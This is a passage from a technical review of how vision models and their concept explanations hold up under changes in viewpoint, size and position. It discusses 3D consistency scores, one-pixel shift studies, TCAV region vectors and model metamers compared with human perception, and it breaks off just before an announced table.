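For each photograph x, Pham and colleagues take the concept's attribution map A(x), keep the positive shares and scale them to add up to 1. They then turn the mesh to match the object's pose in the photograph and project the map onto it. Each triangle q receives the total of the pixels that fall on it:

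Ω_q(x) = Σ_{p on q} A_p(x).

The score compares these totals for every pair of the n test photographs in which the concept appears:

3D-C = 1 − ½ · (1/n²) Σ_{x≠x′} Σ_q |Ω_q(x) − Ω_q(x′)|.

Half the sum of the differences is the share of the explanation that would have to move for the two projections to match. For example, in one photograph of a bicycle, 0.6 of a concept's attribution might fall on a triangle of the saddle and 0.4 on a triangle of the frame. In another photograph, the same triangles might get 0.2 and 0.8. The differences add up to 0.8, so 0.4 of the explanation would have to move, and the overlap is the remaining 0.6.

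Pham and colleagues leave out concepts that appear in fewer than half of a class's test photographs, because a concept found in only a few images could look consistent by chance.

The experiments used four collections of images. Pascal3D+ has about 30,000 photographs of 12 kinds of rigid object, such as aeroplanes, bottles and sofas. ImageNet3D has more than 86,000 photographs, with 189 usable classes. OccludedP3D+ contains images from Pascal3D+ with between 20% and 80% of each object hidden. OOD-CV has images of ten classes of object with unusual poses, shapes, surroundings or textures, or in bad weather.

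The comparison covers nine other methods, all using a ResNet-50 backbone and 20 concepts per class. CRAFT, ICE, MCD and PCX extract concepts from an already trained network, in this case NOVUM. LF-CBM is a concept bottleneck model that does not need human-labelled concepts, and MGProto is a recent part-prototype network.

| Method | Pascal3D+ | ImageNet3D | OccludedP3D+ | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
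| CAVE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| NOVUM with ICE | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NOVUM with CRAFT | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NOVUM with MCD | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| NOVUM with PCX | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| TesNet | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| MGProto | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| LF-CBM | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| PIP-Net | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

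CAVE has the highest score on every collection. Its lead over the prototype networks is expected because training tied its features to places on a surface, while those networks were trained only on class labels. The comparison with ICE and CRAFT is more informative because they worked on a version of NOVUM trained with recorded poses, whereas CAVE used only estimated poses. CAVE still scored 0.12 to 0.14 higher on the two collections of ordinary photographs.

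CAVE was also more accurate than the prototype networks tested on ImageNet3D. It classified 84.6% of images correctly, compared with 77.9% for TesNet, the most accurate of those networks, and 51.0% for PIP-Net.

### Why even a good concept scores low

On Pascal3D+, two projections of a CAVE concept overlap by only 0.40 on average. A perfect score is impossible for most objects, because each image shows only one side of the object.

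A concept that always covers the whole visible surface of a bicycle's saddle would score only about 0.5 if half of the photographs showed the bicycle from the left and half from the right. It would land on the same triangles in two photographs from the same side, an overlap of 1, but on different triangles in two from opposite sides, an overlap of 0 if we ignore any triangles on top that both views show. About half the pairs would be of each kind. CUB's separate labels for left and right eyes cause the same problem for the consistency score.

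CAVE's results for individual classes fit this explanation. Its concepts scored 0.80 for television monitors, which people usually photograph from the front, but only 0.24 for bicycles, 0.22 for aeroplanes and 0.17 for boats. Scores are therefore hard to compare between classes. Comparing two methods on the same class is more meaningful because both are tested on the same photographs.

The score also does not measure how far a concept's attribution moves. If all of it moves to another triangle, the overlap is zero, whether that triangle is next to the original or at the other end of the object. A finer mesh would therefore tend to give lower scores for the same small movements.

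It is unclear how the researchers treated the background. Background pixels fall on no triangle, so under the published formula, two maps that lie entirely on the background would both have empty projections and count as a perfect match. The researchers probably handled this differently in practice. PIP-Net put only 13% of its attribution on the object in a related test, so the formula would give it a score near 0.9, but its published score on Pascal3D+ is 0.09.

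The score is accurate only if the mesh matches the object's shape. Pham and colleagues use a standard mesh for each class and acknowledge that it does not capture every difference in shape. If the mesh shows a saloon car and the photograph shows a van, pixels from the van's windscreen may be matched to the saloon's bonnet. They also say that CAVE's fixed shapes do not suit bodies that bend and move, such as people's. Birds would pose the same difficulty because they fold their wings and turn their heads.

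The consistency measure uses recorded poses where a dataset has them and estimated poses elsewhere. An error in the pose places the explanation on the wrong part of the mesh. CAVE was also trained with estimated poses. The estimator, Orient-Anything, judged an object's horizontal direction to within 30 degrees for 94% of the training images in Pascal3D+, but for only 48% of those in ImageNet3D. It often failed on symmetrical objects such as boats and tables. A concept trained on such errors may respond to the left side of one boat and the right side of another, which lowers the consistency score even though the label remains correct.

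These training errors seem to have done little harm overall. When Pham and colleagues trained CAVE on recorded poses, its score rose only from 0.40 to 0.42 on Pascal3D+ and from 0.40 to 0.43 on ImageNet3D. Approximate poses are apparently enough to link a concept to a region of an object's surface.

### Unusual poses and hidden parts

CAVE is a classifier designed to handle changes in pose, but on the OOD-CV benchmark it was least accurate when objects were in unusual poses. It correctly classified 72.8% of these objects, compared with 77.6% in bad weather, 81.2% with unusual shapes, 83.0% in unusual surroundings and 83.3% with unusual textures.

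The effect of pose varied greatly between classes. CAVE recognised about 90% of buses with unusual shapes or textures but only 22% of those in unusual poses, while it recognised 88% of aeroplanes in unusual poses. This may be because people photograph aeroplanes from below, from the side and in banked turns, but usually photograph buses from street level. The figures for single classes are rough because only 8% of the images in the collection show unusual poses.

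Pham and colleagues report that pose also reduced 3D Consistency the most, but the evidence for this is weak. Scores for the five kinds of change ranged only from 0.227 for pose to 0.239 for shape, a smaller difference than the standard deviation between training runs for pose (0.018). CAVE was clearly worse at naming objects in unusual poses, but its concepts did not drift measurably more over the surface than under the other four changes.

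Consistency also fell as more of the object was hidden. CAVE's score on Pascal3D+ dropped from 0.40 to 0.29 with 20% to 40% of the object covered, and to 0.21 with 40% to 60% covered. At the highest level of occlusion it was 0.20, but this understates the decline because, for four of the 12 classes, no concept appeared in enough photographs for Pham and colleagues to calculate a score.

### People and networks at a glance

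None of these tests included people. Kheradpisheh and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons of how people and CNNs recognise objects from different angles. They used about 16 three-dimensional computer models for each of five categories: aeroplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships. They rendered these at seven levels of variation in size, position, rotation within the picture and rotation in depth. Nothing varied at the first level. At the third, each rotation was a random angle of up to 30 degrees, and the ranges continued to widen through the seventh. The background was either plain grey or a photograph of an unrelated scene.

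Twenty-six people took part. Each picture appeared for 25 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 25 and then a pattern of visual noise. The noise was meant to interrupt processing before signals could travel back from higher to lower visual areas, so that people had to rely on a single forward pass, as a CNN does. They then pressed one of five keys to name the category.

The researchers tested eight CNNs by training a simple classifier on each network's activations. On plain backgrounds, most of the networks matched people at every level. On natural backgrounds at the seventh level, two eight-layer networks did not differ significantly from people, and the best layer of a 19-layer network was significantly more accurate than people.

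A network's success on objects in a standard view is almost no evidence that it tolerates changes of viewpoint, so a test needs large changes. At the easiest level, where the objects did not vary, a classifier that used only the raw brightness of each pixel did better than most of the CNNs, even on natural backgrounds. By the seventh level, its accuracy had fallen to chance.

Kheradpisheh and colleagues concluded that deep networks could equal people even when views varied a great deal, but the networks had important advantages. The classifier learned from 300 pictures of each category, or about 19 of each 3D object model, at the same level of variation as the test. The test pictures came from the same pool, so the classifier was probably showing trained invariance, recognising models it had already learned in other views. People had only a few practice trials, and some of their errors may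 have come from pressing the wrong key.

The experimenters also deliberately cut viewing short, so the result concerns what people can recognise in a glance. With more time, people can look again, move their eyes and compare parts. Size, position and both kinds of rotation varied together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difficulty came from rotation in depth.

Networks could match people's accuracy without representing the same objects as similar. The researchers compared which pairs of images each network represented similarly with which pairs people tended to put in the same category. The correlations were low, about 0.2 to 0.3 at best. Among the eight-layer networks, the most accurate did not have the most human-like representations.

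### Matching an object from two sides

A harder test is to show people and networks an object they have never seen, then check whether they can recognise it from another side. Tyler Bonnen and others published a large benchmark of this kind in 2024. Each trial has three pictures, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs and tables, while others are abstract shapes with no name, so knowing the category does not help.

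More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials over the internet. No object appeared twice in a participant's main trials, so participants could not learn it through repetition. The benchmark therefore tests online invariance.

Networks trained on separate photographs did badly. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that people scored 78.9% and DINOv2-Large scored 28.5%, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Larger versions of DINOv2 and models such as CLIP also scored far below people. For each trial, the researchers compared the network's features for the three pictures and took the picture whose features were least similar to the others' as the network's answer. This method can pick the wrong picture because two different chairs seen from the same angle can have more similar features than one chair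 seen from two angles.

*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) found the same weakness in smaller regions. It tested whether models gave similar features to the same physical point in two views of a scene or object. Every model did worse as the viewpoints moved apart, though some declined much more steeply than others. DINOv2 did best, but all the models did poorly when the viewpoint changed a lot.

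This matters for the C²-score because it relies on DINOv2's features. If DINOv2 represents the front and back of a wheel differently, a concept that correctly identifies the wheel from both sides will score lower. A low C²-score could therefore reflect DINOv2's dependence on viewpoint as well as the concept's.

### A model that matches people

One model has since closed the gap with humans on the benchmark. Bonnen and colleagues tested VGGT, a transformer trained on sets of pictures that show the same scene from several positions. It learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each visible surface is. VGGT scored 83.0% and humans averaged 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant across the 21 sets of trials. It had no training on the task or on any of the benchmark's pictures.

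VGGT does not name an odd one out, so the researchers inferred its choice from how confident it was about depth. For each pixel, the model predicts a depth and a confidence c. If e is the error in the depth, the main part of the training penalty is

c · e − α log c,

where α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, but the second term rewards confidence. The penalty is smallest when c = α/e, so the model learns to halve its confidence when it expects twice the error. Two views of one object help it to work out depth, while pictures of different objects do not fit together. Bonnen and colleagues gave VGGT the pictures two at a time and chose the one whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

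VGGT's first stage is DINOv2-Large, which scored 28.5% on its own. DINOv2's features must therefore contain much of the information needed to match objects across views, even though comparing the features directly does not reveal it. An interpretability researcher could draw the wrong conclusion from either result alone. A concept in DINOv2 may respond differently to two sides of an object while later layers can still identify both as parts of the same object.

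Learning from several views is not sufficient for human-level perception of 3D shape, although Bonnen and colleagues conclude that it is. In their tests, VGGT reached the human level, but three other models that also learned from several views (DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3) did not. Something else about VGGT, such as its design, size or training data, must matter too.

*Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) reports that current learned 3D reconstruction models can find geometric support in sets of pictures that do not show one consistent scene. This is compatible with VGGT's score, because picking the odd one out only requires mismatched pairs to get lower confidence than the matching pair. But it suggests that such a model's confidence would be a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same object without a third picture for comparison.

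People also tended to be less accurate on trials where VGGT was less confident in its choice. Bonnen and colleagues divided the trials into 30 groups by the model's confidence. People were right 63.0% of the time in the lowest-confidence group and 92.5% of the time in the highest.

Bonnen and colleagues also recorded the layer of VGGT at which the correct answer emerged and remained stable. People took about 3.2 seconds on average on the trials that the model solved in the earliest layers and 4.2 seconds on those it solved in the latest. The correlation between layer and response time was 0.80 across groups of trials, but averaging within groups removes most of the variation between trials. After they took the model's confidence into account, the correlation was only 0.16. They accept that hard trials may simply require more work from any system, whatever its method.

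People therefore looked at these pictures for more than a hundred times as long as Kheradpisheh's participants did, and Bonnen and colleagues note that their response times reflect a series of eye movements. VGGT processed each pair in a single pass. Its score matches that of people who could study the pictures, which is a more demanding standard than the performance of people who saw brief, masked images in the 2015 study.

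An odd-one-out test does not show whether a model can follow one part of an object, such as the leg of a chair, from one view to the next. Bonnen and colleagues examined this by marking points on an object in one picture and measuring which places in a second picture VGGT's middle layers drew on most when processing each point. In their examples, these places were on the same part of the object as the marked point, even though the part had moved in the image. This is close to what a viewpoint-tolerant part concept should do, but the researchers chose the points by hand and showed only a few objects. A larger test could use photographs with marked parts and count how often the model matches a point to the right part, leaving out parts that are not visible in the second view.

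## Size and position

A concept should survive changes in an object's size or position more easily than changes in viewpoint, because resizing or moving an object within the picture doesn't bring new surfaces into view the way turning it in depth does.

Spires usually appear near the top of a photograph with sky around them, and photographers tend to stand where the whole church fits in the frame. The images that most strongly activate a hypothetical "church tops" unit could therefore all show spires even if the unit responds only to spires of about the size they have in such photographs, or to anything narrow and pointed near the upper edge. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows where eight sparse autoencoder units respond in photographs of churches, but maps like these don't show what would happen if the same church were smaller or lower in the frame.

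### Why convolution helps with position but not size

A convolutional layer slides the same filter over the whole image, so when a pattern moves, the response moves with it. But the filter covers a fixed number of pixels, so a larger copy of the pattern gives it different pixel values.

Convolution alone preserves a filter's response when a pattern moves, but not when it changes size. For example, a filter might have the weights −1, 1, 1, −1, and a row of pixels might show a pale spire two pixels wide against a dark sky: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The response is 2 where the filter is centred on the spire. If the spire moves one pixel to the right, the response of 2 moves with it. If the spire becomes four pixels wide, the highest response is 1, and the response at the centre of the spire is 0. A network can learn to combine filters for narrow and wide spires, much as InceptionV1 combines filters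 for left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

If a later step adds up the responses across the whole map, the total is the same wherever the spire is. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain why this guarantee fails in practice. Most CNNs save computation by downsampling, meaning that some layers keep only every second position. If a church-top unit responds only when a spire is exactly centred in its window, and the layer keeps the even positions, a spire centred on an odd pixel produces no response. These losses build up over many layers. By the paper's count, InceptionResNetV2 downsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so the total is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

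The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before downsampling. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a row of seven pixels in which only the middle one is bright. Blurring it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0. Moving the bright pixel one place to the left gives 1, 6, 1, 0 instead. Both results add up to 8, so the shift doesn't change the total. But networks also contain non-linear steps, and if the next one sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

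Blurring helps part prototypes even less, because ProtoPNet and PIP-Net use the highest value in the map instead of the total. In this example, the highest value is 4 in one row and 6 in the other, even before the non-linear step.

Image borders cause a separate problem. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new part enters on the other. Many networks also surround the image with zeros, so a filter near the edge receives different input from one in the middle. This matters for spires, which are often close to the upper edge.

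### Moving or enlarging a picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss tested how moving or enlarging an image by one pixel affects six pre-trained CNNs, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a square from each photograph, then moved the square by one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels along its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. They also kept the small picture in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

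Moving the square changed ResNet-50's top label for 6% or 14% of the photographs, depending on which of two published versions was used. Moving the small picture on black changed it for 20% or 29%. For the more modern networks, a one-pixel shift or enlargement changed the label about 30% of the time when the picture was about 100 pixels across, and about 10% of the time when it was about 220 pixels across, close to the size used in training.

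Many of these label changes may be minor, because some ImageNet classes are very similar. In the ResNet-50 version that changed its label for 20% of the small pictures, the probability of the original top class moved by only 0.086 on average. However, Azulay and Weiss show individual cases in which the top class's probability fell sharply after a shift too small for people to notice.

These networks were sensitive to small shifts even though they had trained on randomly placed and resized crops. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to tolerate shifts only in pictures that resemble their training images, which reflect photographers' habits. Almost every ImageNet photograph of a Tibetan terrier, for example, is a centred close-up of its face. To test their explanation, they measured how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest training images. One-pixel shifts had almost no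 effect on the pictures most like the training images but changed the label for nearly 30% of those least like them.

Sensitivity to shifts also grew with depth. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels given by classifiers trained on the networks' early layers, but more for those trained on later layers, where a church-top unit would most likely be. Adding blur to the networks helped only partly, and they still changed their labels for small pictures on a black background about 15% of the time. A CNN with no downsampling was perfectly shift-invariant and about as accurate as one with downsampling, but it was tested on tiny images, and full-sized photographs would require a very large amount of computation.

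### Newer models

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the one-pixel test on larger and more recent models. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed fully visible, and let pixels enter and leave at the border as they would with a real camera. They recorded whether a shift changed the model's label, and whether it changed which of about 1,300 pictures of the same class was most similar in the model's representation. The table gives the percentage of cases that changed after a random one-pixel shift, and the percentage of photographs for which at least one such shift caused a change. OpenCLIP is a public version of CLIP, and AFC is a CNN designed to resist shifts.

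| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Nearest picture, random shift | Nearest picture, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.2 |

DINOv2's labels were more than twice as stable as ResNet-50's, but they still changed. Shifman and Weiss emphasise the last column, which they describe as showing a significant change in representation for about 40% of images. That description is probably too strong, because among 1,300 photographs of churches, several may be almost equally similar to the test picture, and a tiny change in the representation could alter which one is the closest match.

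AFC's output does not change under cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave one side reappear on the other. Its changes in the table must therefore come from the thin strip of pixels that entered or left at the border. DINOv2 has a further difficulty, because a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

Shifman and Weiss also found a way to make existing models less sensitive to small shifts without retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the model, so a slightly shifted picture usually produces exactly the same crop. With DINOv2, this reduced the 37.6% in the last column to about 5%, but also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to about 82.5%. The method removes small shifts before the model receives the image, so it doesn't make the model's own concepts more tolerant of them.

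Vision-language models show similar instability when they answer questions about pictures. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures cyclically by up to 16 pixels and, separately, shrank them to 90% of their size. The shifts changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. Shrinking changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 6% of Gemini's. Newer models have since replaced both, but Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found similar rates when they tested the small model Qwen3-VL-2B on a different set of questions. Shifts changed 6.2% of its answers and rescaling changed 7.9%. Larger models were more accurate but no more robust.

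Average accuracy doesn't reflect most of this instability. In one set of results from Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The model's internal representation of the picture and question barely changed (cosine similarity of about 0.99), so many of the changed answers may have been close calls. But some changes are larger. Rosenfeld and colleagues show a picture of butterflies for which a two-pixel shift changed another model's answer from "yes" to "no", with a large change in the answer's probability.

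### Features that record their own position

A concept can also depend on position, because vision transformers receive information about where each patch is and some of it remains in their later layers. *INSID3* (2026) compares DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, by choosing a point on an object in one photograph and looking for similar patches in another. With DINOv3, patches at the same coordinates as the chosen point scored as highly similar whatever they showed. This bias was much weaker in DINOv2. DINOv3 was also worse at matching points between objects of the same kind (59.8% correct against 66.8%, at the loosest of three tolerances), but removing the positional information improved its matching substantially.

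*AutoRASOR* (2026) found the same bias in DINOv3 using 45 electron microscope pictures of textures, where position should not matter. The model's features for patches near the edge of the picture resembled one another, especially in later layers. A "church tops" direction in such a model could partly represent "near the top of the picture". If the C²-score used DINOv3 instead of DINOv2, it might also overstate the consistency of two unrelated regions near the top of their photographs.

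A model can contain positional information that some later steps don't depend on. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses DINOv2's features to label the object at each place in a picture. The overlap between its labels and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, was 0.762 for ordinary pictures and 0.760 after a cyclic shift, in which whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The classifier had therefore learned to ignore most of the positional bias. Turning the pictures upside down reduced the overlap to 0.476.

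### A concept vector for one region

To find out whether a classifier uses a concept differently in different places, researchers can train separate directions for the concept in each region. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, did this with concept activation vectors, or CAVs. A CAV is a direction that researchers find from examples. They collect pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and train a simple classifier to separate the two sets by their activations a in one layer. The classifier looks for a vector v and a number b such that

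a · v + b > 0

for pictures with stripes and not for the others. The vector v is the CAV.

In a CNN, a contains every channel at every place on the grid, so v has separate weights for each place. If all the example pictures have their stripes on the left, the weights on the left should become large and those on the right should stay near zero. Nicolson and colleagues check this by calculating the length of the CAV at each place (h, w) over its channels d:

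s(h, w) = √(Σ_d v(h, w, d)²).

They then measure how a class depends on the CAV by calculating, for each picture of the class, whether moving the activations slightly in the direction v would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the proportion of pictures for which it would. They compare this score with the scores of CAVs trained only on random pictures.

In the church example, one CAV would come from pictures with spires in the upper half, and another from pictures with spires in the lower half. Suppose that moving along the upper CAV raises the "church" score for 90 of 100 churches, while moving along the lower CAV raises it for 52 and random CAVs raise it for 50 on average. The classifier would then be using spires in the upper half of the picture, but there would be no evidence that it uses them in the lower half.

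The researchers tested the method on computer-generated pictures of coloured, patterned shapes. Some classes depended on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. Since the class was defined by position, this mainly shows that the method can detect a dependence on position. In a preliminary test, a vision transformer showed a similar but much weaker difference.

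The researchers could not choose where objects appeared in ordinary photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges of each picture. For some ImageNet classes, including anemone fish, at least one concept scored above the random level in one region and below it in the other. The researchers present these classes as examples, which don't show how common such differences are. Individual CAVs also had uneven weights across the picture, even when their training examples did not favour any region. The unevenness disappeared only when the researchers averaged many CAVs, so comparing a single pair could be misleading.

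A difference in TCAV scores shows where a concept affects a class's score, which may differ from where a unit responds to it. A church-top unit might respond to a spire at the bottom of the picture even if the spire doesn't affect the "church" score there. To test the unit, researchers could paste the same spire into a picture at several vertical positions and sizes and record the unit's activation each time. They would need to vary position and size separately, because in photographs a distant church is usually smaller and closer to the horizon.

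### Which changes were hardest in 2016

In an early comparison of people and networks, *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) ranked changes in size, position, rotation within the picture and rotation in depth by how much difficulty they caused. They showed people rendered images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals for 25 milliseconds or less. To measure the difficulty each change caused, they held it constant while the other three varied.

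Holding rotation in depth constant helped most, raising people's accuracy on natural backgrounds by about 20 points at the highest level of variation. Size was the next hardest change, followed by rotation within the picture, and position was the easiest. Two CNNs, with 8 and 19 layers, were more accurate than people, and the changes affected them in a similar order of difficulty. As in the group's 2015 study, a classifier learned from pictures with the same variation as the test pictures, so the results show trained invariance.

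The ranking depends on how far each property varied. At the highest level, size and position changed by up to 60% and the rotations by up to 90 degrees, and there is no common scale for comparing these changes. With a smaller range of sizes, changes in size might have been easier for people than rotation within the picture. People may also have found size difficult because the smallest objects were hard to see in a brief flash. In the priming studies, which used familiar objects, changing the size did not measurably reduce priming.

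The one-pixel tests show that CNNs aren't strictly position-invariant, though Kheradpisheh and colleagues described them as position-invariant by design. Both networks in their study were almost perfect when only position varied, but the four categories were very different, so a network's activations could change a good deal before it misclassified a ship as a car.

### Learning to recognise new objects at any size or place

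Biscione and Bowers tested online invariance by training seven standard CNNs on ten classes of rendered objects, such as buses and bottles, and testing them on ten others, such as cars and guitars. Each network was trained with one kind of change: position, size, rotation within the picture, viewpoint, brightness or contrast. In one test, the networks had to pick out the same object from five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right about 90% of the time for every change except viewpoint, where they scored about 70%.

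The researchers also trained a network to judge whether two pictures showed the same object, which let them test new classes directly. After training with changes of position, it was right 95.0% of the time when the position of new objects varied. The equivalent figure for size was 95.1%. Without that training, it was right about 51% of the time in both tests, no better than guessing. The trained network also scored 93% for both position and size on photographs of real objects with the background removed.

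Tolerance of one change rarely transferred to another. Training on varied brightness helped with contrast, and vice versa, but training on varied position did not help with size, nor did training on varied size help with position. A network that has seen spires in many positions would therefore still need to learn to recognise small and large ones. It might not need many examples, since five objects per class (50 in all) worked about as well as 500 per class.

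To rule out networks that are invariant only because they represent everything alike, Biscione and Bowers measured the average similarity I between two versions of the same object and the average similarity U between different objects, then calculated

adjusted invariance = (I − U) / (1 − U).

When I is 0.9, the adjusted invariance is 0.75 if U is 0.6, and 0 if U is also 0.9. The networks trained with a change scored high on this measure for new objects across most of their training range.

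These results can be reconciled with Azulay and Weiss's conclusion that networks tolerate shifts only in pictures like their training images. Training may teach a broad tolerance that carries over to new objects but not to very different kinds of picture. The new objects were still single objects on plain backgrounds, as in training, and picking the best match from five is much easier than keeping exactly the same label after every shift. Retraining an ImageNet network to classify birds could erase even this tolerance.

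Much larger models still have difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of picture. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision-language models on resized and rotated photographs, cartoons, sketches and written symbols. On the size task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.81% with photographs but 82.56% with symbolic sketches. The paper attributes much of the models' apparent invariance to familiarity with the content. A model that recognises a photographed church spire at any size may be relying on its familiarity with churches, and might do less well with a new shape that has no name.

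## Where models and people disagree about what looks the same

In each test so far, a researcher chose the change, such as a new hue or a rotation, so the test can only find failures that someone thought to look for. Researchers can instead search for images that a model represents in the same way as a photograph, whatever they look like, and then ask people what they see. They can also search for the opposite, changes that people barely notice but that greatly alter the model's response. The table shows the two kinds of disagreement these searches can find.

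| | Model represents the images alike | Model represents them differently |
|---|---|---|
| People see the same thing | Agreement | Sensitivity that people lack |
| People see different things | Invariance that people lack | Agreement |

### Working back from a layer's activations

*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes the first kind of search. The researcher passes a photograph through a network and records the activations at one layer, then starts from an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until the image produces nearly the same activations. The final image can differ from the photograph in any way that the layer ignores, so the differences show what the layer is invariant to.

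Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such images model metamers. In the study of human perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. If A is the list of activations for the photograph and A′ the list for the adjusted image, the procedure minimises

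‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, if A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3.5), the difference has length 0.5 and A has length 5, so the value is 0.1.

The search begins with faint random noise on a grey background. At each of 24,000 steps, the program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the value above, then adjusts the pixels to lower it. The network's weights stay fixed.

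Information flows only forwards in these networks, so a close match at one layer produces a close match at every later layer, though earlier layers can still respond quite differently. Metamers from an early layer usually look almost the same as the photograph, while those from a late layer can differ from it much more.

Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of random image pairs matched each other, and the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. They asked people to name the object in the picture. Asking whether the metamer and the photograph looked identical would have been too strict a test, since people can recognise a dog in two photographs even when they see that the photographs differ.

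### What people saw

The photographs came from 16 everyday categories, such as bird, bottle and clock. Online participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and clicked one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people identified 88.8% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

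The first two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, covered ten standard networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. For all ten, people's recognition of the metamers declined from layer to layer and was close to guessing for the last layers, although the networks labelled the metamers as reliably as they labelled photographs. Many metamers from late layers look like noise. People's wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so they were not simply confusing similar animals such as dogs and bears.

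Networks that learned without labels produced much the same results. This is surprising because they were explicitly trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.

A preference for texture does not explain the problem. Training on repainted images, which greatly raised shape bias in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, did not make the metamers more recognisable. A network's accuracy on unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, also did not predict how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 networks, the correlations on two benchmarks were −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant. A network can therefore become more like people at recognising altered photographs without its metamers becoming more recognisable.

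Passing the test would prove little on its own, since a network that copied its input unchanged would pass. Feather and colleagues also caution that human vision may contain the same features as a model that fails, so failure shows only that those features are not enough to explain how people recognise objects.

### Training changes that helped

Compared with standard training, adversarial training made the late metamers of all five networks easier for people to recognise. In this method, a program makes small changes to each training image to mislead the network, and the network learns to label the altered images correctly. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Even with adversarial training, people recognised late metamers less well than photographs.

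Blurring before downsampling, the remedy that Azulay and Weiss discuss for one-pixel shifts, also made metamers from AlexNet's middle layers much more recognisable, but it hardly changed those from its last layers. Feather and colleagues compared this version of AlexNet with another whose first stage imitated the primary visual cortex. The two were equally resistant to adversarial changes, but metamers from the version with blurring were far easier to recognise.

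Resistance to small changes is a poor predictor of whether a network has human-like invariances. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not significant.

### Metamers rarely work on another network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The others generally could not recognise metamers made from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised well tended to be the ones people recognised well. Much of the disagreement with people therefore comes from invariances specific to one trained network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of them.

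*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method adjusts one image to match several networks, switching between them every few steps. Metamers made from the late layers of a single network were still unrecognisable to people, but matching several CNNs could produce natural-looking, recognisable images.

People might also have peculiar invariances, but researchers cannot test this directly because making the test images would require detailed access to a person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system does not need such peculiarities to the same extent, because changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks.

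### How the objective changes the verdict

Earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers share human invariances. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, attribute this mainly to an extra term that some researchers add to the objective:

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖ + λR(x).

Here R(x) depends on the image x itself, and λ sets its weight. Feather and colleagues used no such term in their main experiments. A term that Nanda and colleagues call human-leaning favours images with natural properties, such as smoothness. They also devised an adversarial term, which favours images that look unlike the original photograph.

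To measure how well the models matched human perception, they asked whether each finished image looked more like the photograph or the noise at the start of the search. For most comparisons they used LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look, instead of human judges. The table gives the percentage of images that were closer to the photograph by this measure. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small pictures.

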